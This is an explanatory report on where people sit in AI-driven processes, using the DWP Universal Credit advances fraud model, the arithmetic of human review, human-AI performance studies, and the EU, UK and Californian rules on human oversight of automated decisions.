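# Where people fit in AI-driven processes: oversight, creative work and accountability

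## The places a person can occupy in an algorithmic process

An algorithmic process is a series of steps, at least some of them performed by software, that leads to a decision, a text, an image or a service. Benefit offices, hospitals, employers and armed forces run such processes. People choose the goal, collect the data, check individual results, hear complaints and rebuild the system when it performs badly. The common name for this involvement is "human in the loop", but the term is loose enough to cover very different roles. One organisation can use it for a caseworker who decides every claim, and another for a contractor who labels training examples and never deals with a claimant.

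### One process from goal to redesign

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low incomes. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment may ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. Two DWP documents, both titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describe most of the process. One is the public record of the system, and the other (2025) assesses its fairness. The department withholds the model's design and most details of its training data.

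People first act in the process when they set its goal. DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment and verify their circumstances before it paid an advance. In its fairness assessment, DWP places the model between doing nothing about fraud and demanding evidence from everybody, which it rejects as inefficient and a burden on honest claimants. This choice determines much of what happens later. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, but not how badly the claimant needs the money, so nobody later in the process receives a signal about need.

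The next point where people shape the process is the training data. Developers choose which characteristics of a claim the model may use and which past outcomes it should learn to predict. Here they used the outcomes of earlier advances. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) showed the department's screening as a cycle of six steps, the last of which feeds the result of each review back to the algorithm. If the process still works this way, a caseworker's judgement this year helps determine which requests reach caseworkers next year.

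At the output stage, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) offers a useful distinction between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, because different actors perform them. The model makes the prediction, and a request it flags as high-risk goes in real time to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and decides whether to approve it. The payment system then carries out the decision. Requests that no fraud control picks out are approved automatically. Over three years, staff refused about 7,000 of the requests the model flagged, and DWP told a parliamentary committee that the direct saving was less than £5.0 million.

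A claimant can also appeal against a refusal or make another request. Appeals in cases that the model selected follow the ordinary procedure.

Finally, people can change the system itself. Analysts at the department compare how often the model flags different groups with how often staff then refuse their requests. The 2024/25 results showed that the model over-referred non-UK nationals and claimants aged 45 and above, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. These claimants were therefore more likely to have to find extra evidence, and the department decided to retrain the model.

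Outside organisations also scrutinise this stage. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch accuses the department of bias and secrecy. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry without further action after the department assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That assurance can be true even though non-UK nationals are over-referred, because other characteristics of a claim may correlate with nationality.

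The arrangement is likely to spread. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing another model, which chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that the department says staff will again make all the decisions. The department said in a written answer the month before, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The distinction matters because when a model refers a claim to a decision maker instead, there is still a person between the score and any accusation.

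### In, on and over the loop

A person is *in the loop* when they must approve or decide each case before the process goes on. The employee who receives a flagged advance request is in the loop, because the request is not refused until that employee refuses it. A person is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while they watch and can step in. A standard example is an air-defence system with a human-supervised automatic mode, in which the system engages incoming missiles and an operator can stop it. A person is *over the loop* when they set the goals and limits and review results in aggregate, without seeing each case. The officials who chose to target fraud and the analysts who compared age groups are over the loop.

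These positions apply to individual decisions, and a single process may contain several. In a claims process, for example, a person is in the loop for requests the model flags, while people are only over the loop for requests that go straight through, which those claimants probably don't mind.

What a person can notice and do depends on their position in the process. An employee looking at a 52-year-old claimant's request can see whether it is sound and approve it. But the employee cannot see that the model sends too many people of that age for review, because that pattern appears only when somebody counts thousands of cases. The analyst who counts them can have the model retrained, but cannot get this claimant the money by Friday.

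Writers disagree on the terms. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, the fullest legal treatment, count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including people whom others would describe as on the loop, and they consider the loop itself a misleading picture. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, someone halts or corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers watch results over days or weeks and recalibrate or retrain the system, which is close to what "over the loop" means here. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. They also separate monitoring from intervening. Monitoring is observing the system against some benchmark, which a person can do with only a dashboard. Intervening requires both understanding that something is wrong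 and having the power to change it.

### Three traditions behind one phrase

Some of the confusion is historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three lineages that people now conflate when they talk about humans in the loop.

In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. Automation flies the aircraft for long stretches and the pilot takes over when it fails, so the pilot needs to know what the aircraft is doing and have enough time to act. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the worry is that a machine might kill without anyone having decided that it should. The person's role is to authorise the action, and the debate is about which steps need authorisation. Crootof and colleagues recount that the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to define these weapons by the functions of selecting and attacking targets, leaving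 out others such as navigation. In machine learning, the person is a source of data. People label examples or correct outputs, and developers use the results to improve the model.

By the definitions above, the officer who must consent to each strike is in the loop, and the pilot who watches an autopilot is on the loop. The labeller may be in neither position, because the process does not wait for a label before it handles a case.

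The DWP employee belongs to all three traditions at once. An employee who approves a sound request that the model flagged prevents a harm, and one who declines a request authorises a refusal. Either decision also becomes data, because DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee denies payment. The department's main performance figure, that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection, comes from these decisions. The comparison is fair in one respect, since employees do not know which requests the model chose. But if an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the refusal is labelled incorrectly in the data and counts as a success for the model.

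### What the person is there to do

We can know where a person is in an algorithmic process without knowing why they are there. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers might want a person to play. They offer these as examples, and one person often fills several roles.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a general result to unusual circumstances, or counter bias | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, for a patient who refuses them |
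| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | A pilot recovers an aircraft after the autopilot puts it into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a set of data | A judge passes sentence even where software might predict reoffending better |
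| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A physician keeps the final say over a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | An official signs off results, whether or not the signature changes anything |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader approves each trade in a high-frequency system |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in the cab of an automated truck |
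| Interface | Connect users with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

Most people think of the human role as correcting the system's errors. The usual cautionary example is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, accused those who did not reply of fraud, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these automated determinations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped, but even with a reviewer, nearly half the accusations were wrong. After a class action, the state nevertheless agreed to involve a person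 in every fraud determination.

Several of the other roles have little to do with accuracy. A legislator may want a human judge in sentencing for the sake of dignity, even if the predictions are somewhat less accurate as a result. A person can also serve as a source of friction, which is valuable because it slows the system down.

The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision must understand how the machine reached it but does not need the power to alter it. Someone whose role is to absorb blame only needs to be present. For this reason, Crootof and colleagues want rulemakers to state the intended role openly, and are wary of professions that defend their own jobs by appealing to error correction. If the concern is error, a regulator could also demand a better algorithm, but that option is overlooked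 when the argument is really about employment.

### Serving one purpose and defeating another

A *reviewer* is a person assigned to check an AI system's outputs or actions. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, can undermine any reviewer's work, because a reviewer who goes along with the system doesn't correct its mistakes. In an *override*, the reviewer instead replaces the system's output with a different one.

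The department designed its advances process with this danger in mind. The employee is not told the risk score or that a model made the referral, and some requests in the queue come from a randomly chosen control group. A referral may still suggest that something is wrong, but the larger the share of control cases in the queue, the weaker that suggestion is. This is a sensible arrangement for the corrective role, since the employee has to form a view from the evidence.

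Hiding the score from the employee also defeats the justificatory role, at least in part. An employee who declines a request can give reasons for declining it, but cannot tell the claimant why the department selected it in the first place. This gap matters most for people whose requests staff go on to approve. They wait a median of one day longer than those who receive automatic approval, and some must produce extra evidence, yet they have no refusal to appeal against. If the department showed the employee the score and the features that produced it, the employee could explain the selection, but would be exposed to the influence that the blinding is meant to prevent. The department could instead have a second person, who takes no part in the decision, explain the selection. That would cost money and add another human to the process, with a different job.

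Sometimes a review looks reassuring but corrects nothing. In *nominal review*, a person signs but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who can only tell a frustrated customer that the computer allows nothing else. The clerk may serve as an interface or a stand-in, and may even take the blame, but cannot correct the decision.

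The DWP employee is better placed than the clerk because the employee has real authority to approve. Whether the review is more than nominal depends on things a job description does not settle, such as how many minutes each request gets. DWP enters "N/A" under "required training", which is understandable for staff who never see the tool but leaves open how they learn to recognise a fraudulent request.

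### The places in creative work

In a creative process, a person may conceive a work, make it, select among versions, revise one, or interpret the result. Suppose an art director conceives a magazine cover showing a flooded library. An illustrator could paint it, or an image model could generate forty versions. Somebody selects one and revises it by redrawing a staircase that leads nowhere. A critic, or the artist in a caption, may interpret it for readers. Software can take over any of these activities while people keep the rest.

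Some of the vocabulary of oversight also applies to creative work. An art director who must approve each cover before it goes to print is in the loop, while one who sets a house style and reviews the year's covers afterward is over the loop. Redrawing a staircase in a generated image is a kind of override.

The comparison breaks down because an advance request is either fraudulent or not, even when nobody can establish which, while there is no such fact about which of forty pictures of a library is the right one. An editor can call a picture wrong if it departs from the brief or misrepresents a real building, but beyond that the choice is a matter of taste, and two good editors may choose differently. There are also reasons to keep a person in one of these places besides the quality of the result. The illustrator may want to paint the cover because painting is the work they care about. The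 nearest of the nine roles is the warm body. The name is unkind, but under that heading Crootof and colleagues report the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's argument that meaningful work matters to a person's sense of their own worth.

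## Working out whether a person will improve the result

When outputs can be right or wrong, we can calculate whether review improves accuracy. A reviewer corrects some of the system's errors but replaces some right outputs with wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

### The arithmetic of review

The calculation needs three numbers. The system's accuracy, a, is the share of its outputs that are right. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate*, o, is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After review, the right outputs are those that were right and that the reviewer left alone, a(1 − o), plus those that were wrong and that the reviewer corrected, (1 − a)c:

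joint accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy is simply a. Review therefore helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than a × o.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the system's errors (c = 0.5) and makes one in twenty correct outputs wrong (o = 0.05). The table shows how this reviewer affects the results of three systems.

| System accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right outputs spoiled per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy | Change |
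|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 150 | 35 | 0.815 | +0.115 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 0.905 | +0.005 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 49 | 0.941 | −0.039 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but a better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to spoil. The same reviewer therefore raises the weakest system's accuracy by 11.5 points and lowers the strongest's by almost four. Review stops helping once the system's accuracy reaches c/(c + o), here about 0.91. A reviewer who still catches half the errors of the system that is right 98% of the time could spoil no more than one right output in 98 without making the result worse.

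The two rates may also change as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, which would lower the catch rate as errors become rarer. A reviewer who comes to trust a good system may also override it less, which lowers both rates. If the reviewer accepts everything, both rates are zero, and the organisation pays for a review that does not improve accuracy.

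*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to fill in the formula. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The counts behind those percentages show that copying CORA every time would have produced 36 more right answers than the physicians gave. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a is 0.875. Where it was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, a catch rate of 0.34. Where it was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644, a false override rate of 0.10. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. At these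 rates, the physicians would have improved the result only if the system were right less than about 76% of the time.

### When errors differ in cost

The formula gives every error the same weight, but in many processes some errors do more harm than others. If an uncorrected error does harm M and a false override does harm F, review is worthwhile when (1 − a)cM is greater than aoF, leaving aside the reviewer's pay and the delay. For the system that is right 98% of the time, the reviewer corrects 10 outputs and spoils 49, so review is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a spoiled output. That could easily be true of a scan, where the error is a missed tumour and the false override leads to a second appointment. It is less likely to be true if the override withholds money or treatment.

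The reviewer also has to catch the most harmful errors, and may miss them even when the average catch rate is high. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations and had specialists grade the possible harm of each action or omission. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A reviewer can check a bad recommendation against the patient's notes, but an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one. It makes sense to calculate c separately for severe errors, even if there are too few for a precise figure.

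### Better than the human, or better than either

Researchers use two tests of benefit. The first, often called *augmentation*, is whether the person and the system together do better than the person alone. The second, *synergy*, is whether they do better together than either one does alone. The physicians working with CORA passed the first test but not the second.

The first test is the right one when the system cannot run by itself, perhaps because the law or professional rules require a person to decide. A hospital, for example, would need to know whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. The second test matters when the organisation is free to choose any of the three arrangements. A manager who could automate a step entirely learns little from finding that the tool helps staff, since the tool might do better without them. The formula above instead compares the pair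 with the system alone, which is the same as the second test whenever the system outperforms the person.

The main evidence on both tests comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

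On average, the combinations beat the human alone by 0.64, but they fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The second result varied a good deal with the kind of task and with which partner was stronger:

| Results included | Number of effect sizes | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| Deciding among options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 34 | +0.19 |
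| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 |

The gain for creating content is based on few results and could be zero, although the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that making a text or image involves both work that needs insight and routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do the parts they are good at. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

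Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows of the table. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the whole difference came from what people did with its answers. By the formula, the bird group must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

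The losses in the fourth row are measured against the AI alone, so they don't show that joint results get worse as models improve. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", infer from them that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. But when the AI was the stronger partner, the combinations still beat the human alone by 0.74. In the worked example, joint accuracy rises from 0.815 to 0.941 as the system improves, even though the reviewer goes from helping to hindering. For the joint result to get worse, the reviewer's performance has to fall sharply. If a system improves from 0.90 to 0.95 and o stays at 0.05, the catch rate would have to fall from 50% to below 5%.

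The average is also a poor guide to any single process. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the effect sizes were positive. Most of the experiments measured average performance, so they cannot show whether a person prevented a few disastrous errors while causing many trivial ones. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that such a trade-off could justify keeping someone in the process.

### Does the pattern hold for newer systems?

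The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's systems, and many used simple classifiers that nobody would now choose. The problem may also have been going away, since the loss was about half a standard deviation in studies from 2020 and 2021 and roughly zero in those from 2022 and 2023.

The loss persists in *AutoAnalysis*, an update that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published in October 2026. The update covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with their first analysis. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The latest run includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat the human alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever partner did better alone. That loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

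The second figure depends on only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in ten came from a comparison that also tested the AI alone. Researchers in this field still mostly ask whether the tool helps the person. The update's evidence is also dated, because it admits only peer-reviewed papers, and the models in those papers are often a generation or more old. People checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. Encouragingly, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation and other features of those experiments may explain it.

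Medicine has the most trials with practising professionals, and the pattern there is similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials from 2024 to 2026. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, AI help raised physicians' scores, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

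Wu and colleagues ran a trial with a more recent model, GPT-5.4. They gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each, some with ordinary reference sources and some with AI. The physicians wrote better management plans with AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. Many made little use of the AI. When they did consult it, they averaged 1.8 exchanges, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model alone.

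People also relied too little on the AI in a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). The model was right 90% of the time, but people who saw its verdicts were right only 76% of the time. They must have overturned roughly one in seven of its correct verdicts, or more if they caught some of its errors.

In some recent experiments, people did improve the result. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems. Alone, they got little more than a third right, but the teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on the team. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, so people seem to have contributed mainly by choosing well between them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court papers in cases where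 one side never responded. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and matched or outperformed it on most requirements.

In both experiments the weaker partner improved the result, which we would not expect from the 2024 averages. But the formula allows for this because it does not include the person's unaided accuracy, and someone may recognise a wrong answer even if they could not have produced the right one.

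The experiments may also underrate what people could do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and without learning which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better on average than the stronger of the two alone (+0.12), while without feedback they did worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so this is only a reason to test trained reviewers. Staff who use a system daily may do better than these volunteers if someone tells them when they were wrong.

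In 2026, AI still usually helps people, but people often fail to improve on an AI that outperforms them. There are enough exceptions that an organisation should measure its own process.

### Measuring before deciding

Organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The article recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. In practice, it is often hard to find out which decisions were right. A judge who demands cash bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it, and refusing a benefit advance leaves no record of whether the claimant was honest.

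*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly assigned whether a judge would see an algorithm's recommendation on bail. Nobody knows what share of defendants would have behaved well if released without bail, but random assignment made that share the same, on average, in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The trial can therefore show whether the recommendations help the judge, but not how often the judge is right. The algorithm never decided a case alone, so the method gives a range for its performance instead of a single figure.

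The algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail too often. Knowing whether the person or the algorithm does better alone is therefore not a substitute for testing the two together.

A workable version for most organisations has six steps.

1. Draw a sample from the cases the reviewer would actually see, because the system's accuracy on them may differ greatly from its overall accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the model was right on only 46 of the 122 questions it was least confident about.
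2. Establish the right answers independently of both the system and the reviewers. Where that is impossible, use a randomised comparison like the one in Dane County.
3. Decide what each kind of error costs before anyone sees the results.
4. Run the system on every case, and assign the cases at random to people who see its output and people who do not. Give both groups practice with feedback first.
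5. Calculate a, c and o, and compare the joint result with the person alone and the system alone. Check how many errors the catch rate rests on. A thousand cases from a system that is right 98% of the time contain about 20 errors, and a reviewer who catches 10 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.
6. Repeat the test whenever the system changes, since a reviewer who improved the old version may make the new one worse.

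## What the law requires of human review

An organisation may have a legal duty to keep a human reviewer even if it finds that the reviewer makes its process less accurate. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain systems. Data protection law in the EU and Britain restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and a Californian statute allows only clinicians to deny certain medical care. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

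### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

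The central provision is Article 14, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Riskier and more autonomous systems need stronger measures. The provider can build these into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

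Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples here are based on a hypothetical tool that ranks job applicants.

| Provision | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | Know that the tool handles career breaks badly, and notice when scores suddenly fall |
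| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Recognise that a low rank may colour the reading of a CV |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is a position among applicants and not an 80% chance of success in the job |
| 14(4)(d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Interview somebody whom the tool ranked last |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt | Stop the process before the rejection emails go out |

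The provision on automation bias is probably the hardest to enforce, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still defer to the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear standard for judging whether an overseer recognises the bias, or whether oversight as a whole is effective. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes the scholar Ben Green's proposal to move the burden from individual reviewers to institutions.

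Paragraph 4 does not require anyone to approve each case. For some systems, a person on the loop who understands the system, watches it and can stop it may be enough.

Paragraph 5 does put people in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each wrongly confirms a false match one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm it one time in 25, but if the second follows the first, the rate stays at one in five. If both look at the same blurred image, the rate will probably be somewhere in between. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

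### The deployer's duties and the new dates

*Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

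Deployers are otherwise free to organise the work as they like, so the Act sets no maximum caseload. They still need evidence to show an inspector. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them.

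| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under EU safety law (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| On the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly from that date on |
| As in the previous row, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

According to the regulation's preamble, the dates changed because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that they will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

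The law treats existing systems differently from new ones. A private employer that starts using a ranking tool in 2026 may never have to meet Article 14 for that tool if the supplier never significantly changes its design. A benefits agency with an equally old system has until August 2030 to comply.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

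The Court treats this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An organisation can therefore comply by having a person genuinely take each decision, or by relying on contract or consent and making a person available to those who ask.

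SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When OQ asked for the data SCHUFA held on her, the company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

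The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score that plays such a determining role is itself an automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not formally taken, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how it was calculated.

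The ruling did not ban credit scoring, because the exceptions remain available. The Court did not give a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. The case concerned a score that one company passes to another, so the ruling does not directly settle cases where one organisation both calculates and reviews the score. Under the ruling, however, adding a bank employee at the end of the process will not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

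The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

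The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the two sides adopt a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, to permission with safeguards. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.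 Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define the phrase, though anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that settle particular kinds of case. For now the fullest explanation is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, whose consultation closed in May. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

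- review the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person should review every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of each review. Spot checks do not count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before anyone's case arises.

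The ICO applied this reasoning to recruitment after finding that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool sorts candidates into red, amber and green. The manager can see every answer and has been trained to review all the scores, but reviews the green candidates closely and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button, so the same process can make solely automated decisions about unsuccessful candidates but not about successful ones.

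The fourth criterion is hard to apply to the blind review that DWP uses for benefit advances, because an employee who does not know that a model flagged a request cannot take the model's logic into account. A refusal after this review is probably still a human decision, since the model never recommended it. DWP's automatic approvals may be the harder case. The ICO treats approving a benefit as having a legal effect, just like refusing one, so these approvals may need the statutory safeguards.

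### A decision only a clinician can make

California's rule for health insurers, which took effect on 1 January 2025, is narrower and much more concrete. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

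RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* explains that insurers can still use AI to assist a review, as long as it does not make the final decision to refuse or change care. The state can inspect the tools. When an insurer refuses care, its letter to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number or extension, so a doctor who suspects that nobody read the file can call and ask.

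The statute also normally sets a deadline of five business days for a request made before or during treatment, and no more than 72 hours for an urgent one. But it sets no minimum time for reading a file, so a licensed physician can still approve a machine's refusals in a hurry.

### A clerk with 200 scores a day

Suppose a clerk at a lender receives 200 applications a day, each with a credit score from an outside agency and a recommendation to accept or refuse. The clerk confirms or changes each recommendation. In a working day of seven and a half hours, the clerk has two minutes and 15 seconds per application if the clerk takes no breaks.

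In the EU, if low scores lead to refusal almost every time, the agency's score may itself count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling, despite the clerk's confirmation. The agency would then need one of the exceptions. When the AI Act's duties begin to apply to the scoring system, the lender will also have to show that whoever oversees it has the training, authority and support to disregard it.

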